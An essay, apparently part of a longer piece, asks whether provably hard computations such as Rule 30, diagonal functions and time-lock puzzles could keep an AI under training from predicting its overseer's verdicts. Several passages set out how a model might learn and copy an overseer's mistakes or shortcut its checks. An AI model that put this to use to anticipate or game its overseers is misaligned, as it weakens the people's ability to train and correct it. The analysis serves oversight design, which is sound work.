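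All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's page about them. On the third, Wolfram expects that some method needs fewer than *n*² updates, and he would count finding one as a partial result. Mathematicians have made more progress on whether the column repeats. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that no finite starting pattern produces a centre column of a single colour. Every later row is also a finite pattern, so the column can't permanently become one colour later either. Neither result establishes how much computation it takes to find a cell.

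Even a proof that Wolfram is right would help an overseer little. Suppose the overseer can run a billion updates, as in the earlier example, which is enough for about 31,600 rows. If the answer to the third question is yes, a shortcut might still take only about 31,600 steps, about three times as many as honest reporting. A predictor wouldn't need that shortcut, because only the row number changes from one question to the next, so it could look up the answer in a table. A table of the first 31,600 centre cells takes up 4 kilobytes, and Wolfram has published the first billion, which fit in 125 megabytes.

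An overseer would instead have to put the question into the starting row, so that each question begins a different run. A starting row of 100 cells allows too many questions for a complete table of answers. But the prize question concerns only the run that starts from a single black cell, so answering it would not settle the case where the starting row varies.

### Rules with shortcuts

A complicated-looking pattern can have a simple shortcut. Under Rule 90, a new cell is black exactly when its upper left and upper right neighbours differ. Starting from one black cell, this produces Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. The cell 28 places right of centre at step 100 corresponds to the binomial coefficient "100 choose 64", where 64 is half the sum of 100 and 28. The cell is black if this coefficient is odd. Édouard Lucas proved in the nineteenth century that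 it is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of 64 has a 1 in the same place in that of 100. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 64 is 1000000, so the cell is black. The check involves seven binary digits, whereas running the rule for 100 steps takes about 10,000 cell updates.

Rule 150 makes a cell black when an odd number of the three cells above are black. Wolfram gives a similarly short formula for the column next to the centre of the rule's pattern. Counting the starting row as row 1, the cell in row *n* is black if *n* written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros.

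Rule 30 is very close to Rule 150. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, middle and right cells above, then:

Rule 150: new cell = *p* + *q* + *r* (mod 2)

Rule 30: new cell = *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* (mod 2)

Under Rule 150, the effects of separate starting cells add up, so one can work out what each cell does alone and combine the results. The product *qr* in Rule 30 prevents this, because it makes the effect of one cell depend on its neighbour.

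Rule 30 has shortcuts near its edges. Every diagonal parallel to its right edge repeats, with a period that is a power of two. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for the eighth diagonal, counting the edge as the first, that consists of three tests on binary digits. That diagonal repeats every 32 rows. Since a million is a multiple of 32, its cell in row one million is white, as it is in row 0.

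These shortcuts don't extend to the centre column, because the centre cell of row *t* lies about *t* diagonals in from the edge and the periods grow with depth. The 54th diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 rows. Rowland considers Rule 30 "almost certainly" irreducible despite this local order. Nersissian separates the work of using a formula from the work of finding it, and doesn't claim that finding it takes little work. Counting only the computation per answer would leave out the work of finding the formula.

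### What is proved about Rule 110

Rule 110 produces structures that move across a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook used them to prove that the rule is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Universality shows only that certain questions about the rule's unlimited future have no general method of solution. As Wolfram points out, it doesn't show how long a particular result takes to compute from a particular starting row. Universality is still sometimes taken as proof of irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call Rule 110 the only elementary automaton proved irreducible, on the grounds that it is universal.

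In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved a result closer to what an overseer needs. They showed that finding the colour of a chosen cell after *t* steps from a given starting row is P-complete for Rule 110. This means that the problem is in P and that a simple conversion turns any other problem in P into an instance of it. If many processors working together could predict Rule 110 in a time that grew only as a power of the logarithm of *t*, they could solve every problem in P similarly fast. Most theorists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

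Even if they are right, smaller speedups remain possible. Many processors might still predict *t* steps in time proportional to √*t*, and a single processor might do it with far fewer than *t*² updates. The result also covers only the worst case. Neary and Woods built special starting rows that encode other computations, and rows that arise from ordinary questions might be much easier to predict. The result doesn't apply to Rule 30 either, which Wolfram expects to be universal but which has none of the visible structures that made Cook's proof possible.

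### A formal definition

Wolfram describes an irreducible process as one whose outcome can be reached only by going through its steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, found this definition too loose to use in proofs. Taken literally, a process wouldn't count as irreducible if someone could compute it by a slightly different route, such as keeping every row in a lightly altered form and correcting it at the end. The definition also can't apply to a single finite result, because the fastest program for that always just prints the answer. It therefore has to cover a function *f*(*n*) for every *n*.

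Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised their definition. The new definition starts from a machine that writes down *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order until it reaches *f*(*n*). Zwirn calls this an E-Turing machine (E for "enumerating"). An approximation of such a machine may write other intermediate results, if a second machine can quickly compute *f*(*i*) from the *i*th one. "Quickly" means in time of order *T*(*n*)/*n*, where *T*(*n*) is the time the fastest possible program takes to compute *f*(*n*). This is about the average time per step.

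A function is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it works through such an approximation for every *n*, and irreducible if every program does so for infinitely many *n*. Zwirn proves that no program for a strongly irreducible function is faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. For a function that is only irreducible, the same holds at infinitely many values of *n*. Both results assume that the function has a fastest program, up to a constant factor, and some functions don't have one.

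The weaker version would protect an overseer poorly. Zwirn constructs an example by spreading the values of a strongly irreducible function over the odd numbers and setting the result to 1 for every even number. The new function still counts as irreducible, but half its values take no work to predict. Spreading the hard values further apart, for instance over the powers of ten, would make almost every value easy to predict.

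No natural function is known to meet either definition. Zwirn suggests two candidates but says that neither has a rigorous proof yet. One counts how many of the first *n* strings of symbols belong to a given language. The other counts how many of the first *n* starting patterns in the Game of Life, the two-dimensional automaton from the earlier translation example, are still alive after *n* steps. Both seem to require checking every item, but the evidence for this, as for Rule 30, is that nobody can think of another way.

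### Checking every small machine

Researchers can make progress without a general proof by limiting the number of competing programs and examining them all. Wolfram did this for very small Turing machines in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026). A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to its current state. In Wolfram's version, the tape starts with a number in binary, and the machine stops when its head moves off the right-hand end. With two states and two symbols, there are 4,096 machines. Of these, 2,017 stop on every input, and together they compute 189 different functions.

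Eight of the functions take at least about 2*n*² steps in the worst case for an input of *n* digits. Only one two-state machine computes each of the eight, so no other machine in this class can compute it faster. But the worst case can be far from typical. On inputs of 11 digits, one fairly ordinary machine takes up to 43 steps, with a median of 13.

Wolfram then tried larger machines. Of the 2,985,984 with three states, 352 compute one of the eight difficult functions. Ten of these are slightly faster than the two-state machine, but their running time still grows as the square of the input length. This is mild evidence that the difficulty comes from the function itself and not only from the small size of the machines.

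Another of Wolfram's results shows that such evidence may be weak. Only one three-state machine, apart from an equivalent twin, computes a certain function, and its worst-case running time grows as 2ⁿ for *n*-digit binary inputs. But the function only adds a small correction to its input, and the corrections repeat every 16 numbers, so it is hard only for machines too small to store them. A program that stored all 16 could use the input's last four binary digits to find the right correction, then add it, in a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*. For 40-digit inputs, that would take perhaps a hundred steps instead of about a trillion.

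Wolfram remarks that a large enough machine can include a lookup table for any number of cases, which makes the question of their difficulty "rather moot". A two-state machine has four entries in its rule table, while a large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers. Knowing that no tiny machine has a shortcut therefore does very little to protect an overseer from a network of that size.

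### Storing repeated work

A stored table can also speed up Rule 30 itself. After ten steps, the colours of ten neighbouring cells depend only on the starting colours of the 30 cells centred on them. Those 30 cells have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible patterns, so a table giving the ten resulting colours for each pattern takes about 1.3 gigabytes. One lookup then moves ten cells forward by ten steps and replaces about a hundred updates.

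Larger tables give diminishing returns. A table that moves 13 cells forward by 13 steps takes about 890 gigabytes and replaces 169 updates per lookup. In the earlier example, this would reduce the overseer's billion steps to about six million, still 600 times as many as honest reporting requires. This kind of advice therefore removes some of Rule 30's protection, but not most of it. The danger is a table that exploits a regularity nobody has noticed.

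Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper devised in 1984 for the Game of Life, builds a lookup table as it runs. For each new square block of cells, it computes the state of the block's middle some steps later and stores the result. It combines results for small blocks into results for larger ones, and each doubling in block size doubles the number of steps the stored result covers. When a block recurs, Hashlife looks up the result instead of recomputing it. It can jump ahead by billions of steps on very regular patterns, but few large blocks recur in patterns that look random, and the bookkeeping can then make it slower than direct simulation.

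An overseer's questions may repeat much more than a random pattern. Programs reuse the same libraries and contain the same kinds of mistake, and a reviewer tends to react to them the same way each time. A predictor that stored those reactions could save a lot of work even if the full review had no general shortcut.

### Predicting less than everything

So far the aim has been to predict every cell exactly. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked what happens if we predict less detail. They group the cells into blocks of *N* and make the same kind of table as above, listing what the middle block of each possible trio of neighbouring blocks becomes after *N* steps. Then they discard information by giving several block patterns the same label. The labels form a new, coarser automaton if trios with the same labels always produce results with the same label. If they don't, Israeli and Goldenfeld try another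 labelling or block size.

With this method, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-reversed versions. They didn't know whether these rules resist coarse-graining for a deep reason or the search just needed more computing power. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost all automata can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale.

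The count of 240 overstates how predictable the rules are. Sometimes the coarse automaton is as complicated as the original. One coarse version of Rule 110, for example, groups cells in sixes and only reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63 labels. In other cases the coarse automaton is simple because it leaves out nearly everything of interest. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so labelling that block 1 and every other five-cell block 0 gives an automaton that is entirely 0 after one step. This automaton is always right, but it predicts only that 01010 won't appear.

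Rule 146 is a better example. Its pattern looks random, but if a block of three counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128. Under Rule 128 a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from their edges. A block is therefore black after three steps of Rule 146 only if it and the blocks on either side, nine cells in all, were black at the start. In a random row this happens once in 512 times. Always answering "not black" would be right 99.8% of the time, so the coarse description predicts little better than the base rate.

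Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, makes a more general argument. Wolfram never defines irreducibility exactly, so Tabatabaei Ghomi examines what each possible reading guarantees. One reading appeals to the halting problem, which shows that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Several methods could still each work on a broad range of cases. On another reading, no algorithm has a better growth rate than the process itself, but this guarantee covers only exact answers and describes only what happens as runs become longer without limit. He concludes that, on any reading, irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or have unlimited precision, and that scientists rarely need any of these.

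He is arguing against philosophers who use irreducibility to explain why some natural phenomena are unpredictable, but the point applies equally to an overseer. In training, a model only has to match most of the overseer's verdicts on questions of limited length. It never has to meet the strictest standard, which is the only one at which irreducibility guarantees anything. His argument doesn't show that an approximate predictor exists for any particular process. For example, no one has found one for Rule 30's centre column that does better than chance.

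### Layers and steps

A neural network's layers run one after another, which limits how many successive operations it can carry out in a single pass. This limit might help an overseer, but predicting several steps ahead doesn't always take several successive operations. For a rule that uses only nearest neighbours, a cell's state four steps ahead depends on nine cells in the current row, so a table with 512 entries would give the answer in one lookup.

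William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied the theoretical limits of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute, in one pass, only what circuits of fixed depth can compute. If some problems in P are beyond such circuits, as theorists expect, then no transformer of this kind can predict Rule 110 in one pass for starting rows of every length. They later found two ways around this limit. If the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, it can in principle solve every problem in P. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can follow any process that keeps only a fixed amount of information as it reads.

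The second of these matters for an overseer who works through a file line by line, updating a short checklist. For any stretch of the file, a table can list the final state of the checklist for each possible starting state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one that covers both stretches, and repeating this covers a million lines in about 20 rounds. A network could therefore do in few layers what looks like a million successive steps. The total number of operations doesn't fall, so this shortcut would get around a limit on layers but not a penalty on total computation.

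### A one-bit verdict

An overseer who approves or rejects an answer discards even more information than Israeli and Goldenfeld do, since weeks of reading and argument may be reduced to a single bit. Zwirn proves that irreducibility passes from one function to another if each can be computed quickly from the other. A verdict is quick to compute from a full record of the overseer's reasoning, but nobody can reconstruct that record from the verdict. So even if the reasoning were proved irreducible, Zwirn's theorem wouldn't show that the verdict is too.

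A single bit can be hard to predict, as the cells in Rule 30's centre column are. The difficulty depends on how the bit is derived from the process. Suppose each question sets a random-looking starting row, and the overseer runs Rule 30 for thousands of steps and then looks at 10,000 neighbouring cells. If the starting cells are random, so are the later ones, and about half of the 10,000 will be black, give or take 50 or so. An overseer who approves whenever at least 45% are black will approve every time, and anyone can predict this without running the rule. If the overseer does the same computation but sets the threshold at 50%, the verdict is close to a coin toss, and there is no known way to predict it without doing the run.

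A sensible judge is usually more like the first of these. A verdict on a program shouldn't change because the reviewer read two files in a different order, so good review procedures are designed to ignore such details. The more details a procedure ignores, the more likely it is that a coarse description of the question will be enough to predict the result. This isn't guaranteed, because whether a program contains a fault can be extremely hard to determine even though it doesn't depend on the names of the variables. But that difficulty is in finding the correct answer, not in predicting the overseer's errors, so it doesn't help with test 4.

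An overseer could use Rule 30 to add mistakes that are hard to predict. For example, it might run the rule from a starting point set by each question and give the wrong verdict whenever seven chosen cells all come out black, which would happen for about 0.8% of questions. As far as anyone knows, predicting those mistakes would require running the rule. But the overseer's ordinary mistakes would remain as easy to predict as before, and a model could learn to copy them while ignoring the artificial ones.

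Rule 30 provably passes only the part of test 5 about whether the overseer has enough resources to run the process. Decades of failed attempts to predict it suggest that it might also pass tests 1 to 3 if the question determines the starting row, but it fails test 2 if the question determines only the row number. It fails test 4 because the difficulty of running an automaton is unrelated to the mistakes an overseer would make anyway.

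## Functions proved to need their full running time

The main evidence that Rule 30 has no shortcut is that nobody has found one, but for some other functions there is a proof. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem, which shows, without relying on any unproved assumption, that programs can answer more questions when they have more time. For example, some yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits can be answered in about *n*⁵ steps but not in about *n*².

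*Time Hierarchies* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2007) states the time hierarchy theorem for two time limits, *t* and *T*. If *T* is quick to calculate and *t* log *t* becomes negligible beside *T* as inputs get longer, then some function can be computed in at most about *T* steps, but no program that stays within *t* steps computes it correctly on every input.

### The diagonal construction

The proof builds the function, here called *D*, in three steps:

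1. Take the input *x* and treat it as the text of a program.
2. Run that program on its own text for up to *T* steps.
3. If the program answers "no" within that time, answer "yes". Otherwise answer "no".

Suppose someone writes a faster program *p* to compute *D*. When *D* receives the text of *p* as input, it runs *p* on that text. Because *p* is fast, it finishes in time, and *D* returns the opposite answer. So *p* gives the wrong value for *D* on at least one input, its own text. Every other fast program fails in the same way. With just three programs, the answers might look like this:

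| | Input: text of A | Input: text of B | Input: text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | **yes** | no | no |
| Program B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program C | no | yes | **no** |
| *D* | no | no | yes |

*D* reverses the answers on the diagonal, so its row can't match any of the others. Mathematicians call this method diagonalization.

The theorem has a logarithm because imitating *t* steps of another machine takes up to a constant times *t* log *t* steps. If the constant were 1, an overseer with a billion steps could defeat programs that take up to about 40 million steps, which is 4,000 times what honest reporting takes in the earlier example. But the constant depends on the program. In the simple imitation used in *On Average Time Hierarchies* (Goldmann, Grape and Hastad, 1997), the slowdown can grow with the square of the program's length. To contradict a large neural network this way,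 an overseer would need enough computing power to run the network.

### One mistake per program

The theorem guarantees that every fast program is wrong on at least one input. It must also be wrong on infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many errors, someone could add the correct answers to the program and get a fast one that is always right. The inputs where it fails may still be extremely rare.

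Goldmann and colleagues calculate how rare the mistakes are for a version of *D* that runs whichever program the input begins with. A fast program is wrong on every input that starts with its own text. If that text is 1,000 bits long, the program is guaranteed to be wrong on about one input in 10³⁰². A trillion random training questions would almost certainly include none of these inputs.

To raise this share, they cut the input into blocks, compute a separate diagonal answer for each, and require a program to get every answer right. A program now fails if its text appears at the start of any block. With a million blocks, this happens on 61% of inputs for an 18-bit program. The share approaches 100% for any fixed program as inputs grow, but a 1,000-bit program would need about 10³⁰² blocks before the effect was noticeable.

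### Hard on almost every input

*A note on almost-everywhere-complex sets and separating deterministic-time-complexity classes* (Geske, Huynh and Seiferas, 1991) proves a stronger theorem. With the same gap between *t* and *T*, there is a function that can be computed in about *T* steps, but every correct program for it takes more than *t* steps on all but finitely many inputs.

The theorem covers only programs that are right on every input, but a predictor can be useful to someone trying to anticipate oversight without being perfect. A function can meet the theorem's conditions and still have the answer "no" on almost every input, so a program that always outputs "no" is fast and nearly always right. "All but finitely many" is also weaker than it sounds, because an overseer will only ever ask finitely many questions. Some papers use "almost everywhere" even more loosely. In *New Non-uniform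 Lower Bounds for Uniform Classes* (2016), it means all but finitely many input *lengths*, which allows a program to be right on every input of a given length except one.

Goldmann and colleagues give an explicit function that is slow to compute on most inputs. They divide the input into a short opening string *x*, of about *c* log *n* bits, and a remainder *y*. The function outputs "yes" if no very short program can produce *x* from *y* within *T* steps. Suppose some fast program could compute this for a fair share of openings. A very short program could then use it to test every possible *x* and print the first one that gets a "yes". This is a contradiction, because the very short program would have produced that *x* from *y* within *T* steps.

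Any correct program therefore needs about *T*/(*n*ᶜ log *T*) steps on all but a fraction (2*c* log *n*)/*n*ᶜ of inputs. For 1,000-bit inputs and *c* = 2, at most 0.004% of inputs are easier than this. However, fewer than 40 of the roughly half a million possible openings get the answer "no", because there are few very short programs. Always answering "yes" is therefore right more than 99.99% of the time. The time bound is also weak at this size. With *T* at a billion, it is about 33 steps, ignoring constants, which is too few to read the input.

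In 2000, Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson proved that programs with too little running time can't guess the answers to some functions much better than chance. As Fortnow and Santhanam present the theorem, there is a fixed number *k* such that, for any suitable time limit *T*, some function takes *T*ᵏ steps, and no program limited to about *T* steps gets more than a fraction 1/2 + 1/*T* of the answers right at any sufficiently large input length *n*. With *T* at 10,000, such a program would be right at most 50.01% of the time. For short inputs, where 2^(*n*/2) is smaller than *T*, it replaces *T* in the fraction.

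So it has been proved outright that some functions can't be predicted with little computation on typical inputs, even approximately. The running time depends on *k*, which the survey doesn't specify. The overseer in this example could manage the 100 million steps per verdict needed if *k* is 2, but not the trillion needed if *k* is 3.

These theorems cover deterministic programs. Fortnow and Santhanam describe it as open whether randomized programs can solve more problems in *n*⁴ steps than in *n*². Trevisan and Vadhan, in *Pseudorandomness and Average-case Complexity via Uniform Reductions*, show that randomized programs can also do little better than a coin toss on some problems, but they must assume that some problems solvable in exponential time are hard for such programs in the worst case. Their hard problems also belong to that exponential-time class, so an overseer might be unable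 to compute them.

### How large a table the proofs allow

In Goldreich and Wigderson's result, the predictor may store a table of only log *T* bits, or 13 bits when *T* is 10,000. A weaker result, which Fortnow and Santhanam call folklore, covers larger tables. For some function that takes about *T* steps, every program limited to *t* steps and a table of *n* − log *n* bits errs on at least one input of every sufficiently large length *n*.

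That table is slightly shorter than the input. The proof needs this limit because it sets aside a different input for each possible table, and makes the function's answer there differ from the one a program would give using that table. There are 2ⁿ inputs of length *n* and only 2ⁿ/*n* tables of the permitted size, which leaves enough inputs to repeat this for different programs. Once tables are longer than inputs, there are more tables than inputs, and the proof no longer works. For a 100,000-bit input, the theorem covers tables of up to about 12 kilobytes, while a large neural network stores many gigabytes.

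An overseer with more time could defeat predictors with longer tables by elimination. On the first question, it runs the predictor with every possible table and gives the answer that the fewest tables produce, so at least half the tables are wrong. It repeats this on each new question with the remaining tables, and after *a* + 1 questions it has eliminated every table of *a* bits. But even with 40-bit tables, the first question requires about a trillion runs.

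Proving much more than this would settle a famous open problem. Suppose someone showed that for every *k*, some problem in P can't be solved in about *n*ᵏ steps even with a table of *n*ᵏ bits. According to Fortnow and Santhanam, that would prove that exponential time is more powerful than fast randomized computation. Theorists believe this but had not proved it when the survey appeared. A network's store is in this range, since a trillion bits is roughly *n* to the power 2.4 for a 100,000-bit question.

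### Most functions have no small circuit

Claude Shannon found in 1949 that nearly all functions are hard to predict even with a large table of stored answers. His argument concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. A circuit can have stored answers built into its wiring, so if a function needs a large circuit, no smaller circuit can predict it, even with a table built in.

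Shannon's argument only involves counting. A yes-or-no function on 20 bits assigns an answer to each of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A description of a circuit with 26,000 gates must specify, for each gate, which of 16 possible operations it performs and which two of the 26,020 available signals it takes. That requires about 33 bits per gate, or 867,000 bits altogether, so there are at most 2^867,000 circuits of this size. Circuits of this size can therefore compute fewer than one in 2^181,000 of the functions. In general, most functions on *n* bits need about 2ⁿ/*n* gates.

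The argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, though. An overseer could pick one at random, but it would have to store all the answers in a table. No such table is possible for 100-bit questions, so the overseer needs a function it can compute from a short description but that has no small circuit. Nobody has proved that any natural function meets both conditions. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that a certain explicit function needs at least about 3.1*n* gates. For 20-bit inputs this is 62 gates, whereas a typical function on 20 bits needs more than 26,000.

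Theorists have come closer for classes of problems that take far more computation. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) cites a proof that "symmetric exponential time" contains functions of nearly maximum circuit size. For problems in that class, two competing sides each supply an argument that may be exponentially long, and a judge checks the arguments against each other. For a 100-bit question, an argument could be 10³⁰ bits long, which no overseer could read.

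### Two assumptions that turned out to be false

Because such proofs are so hard to find, theorists have mostly relied on assumptions, including two that were disproved in the autumn of 2026. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, such as 5, −3 and −2 in the list 8, −3, 5, −9, −2. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The other was about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method checks, for each pair of points and each possible stopping place, whether going through that place is shorter, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Decades of work had improved these methods only by factors smaller than any fixed power of *n*. The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses held that the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered.

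*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. Its new algorithm multiplies two long, thin grids of numbers when only some entries of the result are wanted. If the grids are *N* by *D* and *D* by *N*, and *N*²/√*D* entries are wanted, computing them one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and the best method for the whole product takes slightly more than *N*². The new method takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063. It starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 recursive algorithm and skips every branch that doesn't contribute to a wanted entry. Theorists had already worked out how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, as evidence that the grid problem was hard.

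At realistic sizes the saving is tiny. An overseer who runs 3SUM for a billion steps can handle a list of about 31,600 numbers. At that length, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves 0.8% of the work, and the saving reaches one half only for lists of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For shortest paths, a billion steps is enough for a thousand points, and the saving is about 0.3%. These figures ignore the algorithm's hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, and in practice the old methods are still faster.

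So the discovery wouldn't help anyone predict an overseer that runs on today's computers, but it removes a reason to expect that no one will find a better shortcut. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect the exponents to improve further, and for lists of arbitrary real numbers they already have a randomized method with exponent 1.998.

Other evidence for the two hypotheses was weaker than it looked. Researchers had proved that 3SUM needs about *n*² comparisons if each comparison involves at most three of the numbers, and that shortest paths needs *n*³ operations using only addition and taking the smaller of two values. The new algorithm doesn't keep to either restriction, so the proofs don't apply to it. Wolfram's results for small Turing machines are limited in the same way. The two researchers had also tried a similar approach using a different algebraic identity, and it had failed.

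The assumptions were also less independent than they appeared. Because theorists had linked so many problems by conversions, one algorithm refuted a group of hypotheses at once. An overseer that combined several of these problems as insurance would have lost all of its guarantees together. Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed the strong exponential-time hypothesis among those that their method did not refute. But it implies the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which was refuted later that month, so the strong version is false too. OpenAI announced one refutation. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, with an algorithm that also counts the solutions and a computer-checked proof.

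### Constructions that relied on them

Some researchers had used such assumptions to build functions that are hard on average, which is closer to what an overseer needs. In 2017 Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan turned 3SUM, shortest paths and orthogonal vectors into polynomials. A polynomial's value at any point can be recovered from its values at enough random-looking points, so a fast program that was correct on most points would yield a fast program for every point, and thus for the original problem. The conversion is still valid and the polynomials may still be hard, but the hardness assumptions for 3SUM and shortest paths are now known to be false.

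Other constructions assume that Zero-*k*-Clique is hard on random networks. The problem is to find *k* points, all linked to one another, whose link weights add up to zero. Cryptographers had used it to design secret-key exchanges in which an eavesdropper has to do more work than the people communicating. For *k* = 3, the new algorithm lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9983. A designer could assume the lower exponent instead and lose very little, but the only support for it is that nobody has yet improved on it.

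Work on these constructions led to the discovery. An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve them. The model instead found an algorithm that broke the assumption on random networks, then extended it to all networks. This took 16 million tokens of output and no human input. An overseer that relies on an unproved bound therefore risks systems of the kind it oversees finding a way around that bound.

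### Why an overseer would contain a diagonal function

A proved bound avoids that bet, but a diagonal function seems to have no use in an overseer. *D* works out what some program will output and then outputs something different, which has nothing to do with whether an engineer's code works.

A deeper problem is that these theorems rule out prediction by every fast program, and an honest AI may be one. Suppose the verdicts follow Goldreich and Wigderson's function, and the AI's computation, including working out the facts, fits within *T* steps. Honest answers then match the verdicts only about half the time, so the verdicts are useless for training. If the AI computes for longer than *T* steps, the theorem doesn't apply to it, and its own computation may contain a shortcut to the verdict.

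One useful question resembles *D*. Goldmann and colleagues introduce diagonalization with the problem of whether a given program halts on a given input within a set number of steps, which in the worst case takes nearly that many steps to answer. Code reviewers ask similar questions, such as whether a program will crash. Suppose an overseer runs each program for a billion steps and approves it if nothing goes wrong. It will wrongly approve programs that crash later. If the AI has already worked out that a program crashes at step two billion, it can predict the mistake by comparing that number with the overseer's limit.

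Diagonal functions can provably pass tests 1 and 3, and the overseer may be able to run them, depending on *k*. For test 2, the proofs cover only tables too small to matter for a neural network. Diagonal functions fail test 4 because nothing connects their proved difficulty to the mistakes a real overseer makes.

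## Time-lock puzzles

An overseer that uses Rule 30 or a diagonal function has to do all the computation it is trying to force on a predictor. A time-lock puzzle avoids this because its maker keeps a private shortcut.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted a way to keep a message unreadable until a chosen time. A bidder could seal an auction bid until bidding closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years. Encrypting the message with a key short enough that trying every key takes about the right amount of time gives an unreliable delay. A thousand computers could divide the keys among them and finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky solver might find the key early. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner therefore wanted a task that adding more computers would not speed up.

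### Squaring with and without the factors

The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *n*, a starting number *a* and a number of squarings *t*. The solver squares *a*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats both steps on the result, for *t* squarings in total. The final number unlocks the message.

With *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, *n* is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 16:

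| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result is 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 2¹⁰²⁴. Someone who knows the factors can calculate (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60. By Euler's theorem, 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so they can drop any multiple of 60 from the exponent. Since 1,024 is 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

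The saving is much larger with realistic numbers. If *n* has 2,048 bits, the reduced exponent has at most 2,048 bits, and finishing the calculation takes about 3,000 multiplications even if *t* is 80 trillion. Without the factors, the best known method is to do the squarings in order. Finding (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) from *n* is provably as hard as factoring *n*.

The small example also has a shortcut that doesn't need the factors. From the first squaring on, the remainders repeat in the cycle 4, 16, 25, 9, so anyone who notices the cycle can work out that a million squarings give 9. Rivest and colleagues point out that choosing *p*, *q* and *a* carefully guarantees a long cycle, but they expect large random choices to be safe too. The primes do have to be large. The organisers of a 2019 hacking contest set a puzzle of this type with an *n* that was feasible to factor. In *Time Capsule*, goulov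 and ice (2019) explain that they factored it, applied Euler's theorem and skipped the squarings. The contest recorded 120 solutions.

### What is assumed and what is proved

*Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) defines a (*t*, *ε*)-sequential function by two conditions. First, a machine with a modest number of processors can compute it in *t* steps for every input. Second, no machine that runs for less than (1 − *ε*)*t* steps, even with a huge number of processors, has more than a negligible chance of finding the output for a random input. For example, if *t* is a billion and *ε* is 0.01, an attacker needs at least 990 million successive steps to have more than a negligible chance.

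Their security test for delay functions also lets the attacker study the public settings, here *n*, and store whatever it finds before it sees the starting number. This allows the attacker far more than the theorems about diagonal functions do, since they cover only tables shorter than the input. But the test has to limit the attacker's preparation time, because one prime factor of a 2,048-bit *n* fits in 128 bytes, and a predictor that had it could use the maker's shortcut on every puzzle with that *n*. The puzzle's security therefore depends on how hard it is to prepare the right table, however small that table is.

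The definition requires difficulty on typical inputs, and a property of repeated squaring makes this plausible. Suppose someone has stored the fact that ten squarings turn 2 into 16 in the example above, and wants the result for 3. They can find the result for 2 × 3 = 6, which is 64, and divide by 16 to get 4, the correct answer. If they instead store a random number and its result, multiplying by that number turns any starting number into a random one. A fast method that worked for 90% of starting numbers would therefore work 90% of the time on any particular one, so there can't be a few hard cases among many easy ones.

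No one has proved that any function is sequential in this sense. The simplest candidate is repeated hashing. A hash function scrambles its input into a short string, and each output becomes the next input. Cryptographers can prove that this is sequential in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a box that returns a fresh random string for each new input. In that model, nobody can ask for the tenth output without already having the ninth. But a real hash function such as SHA-256 is a published formula, and the proof doesn't rule out a shortcut that exploits it. Repeated hashing also has no known private shortcut, so an overseer would have to do every step itself.

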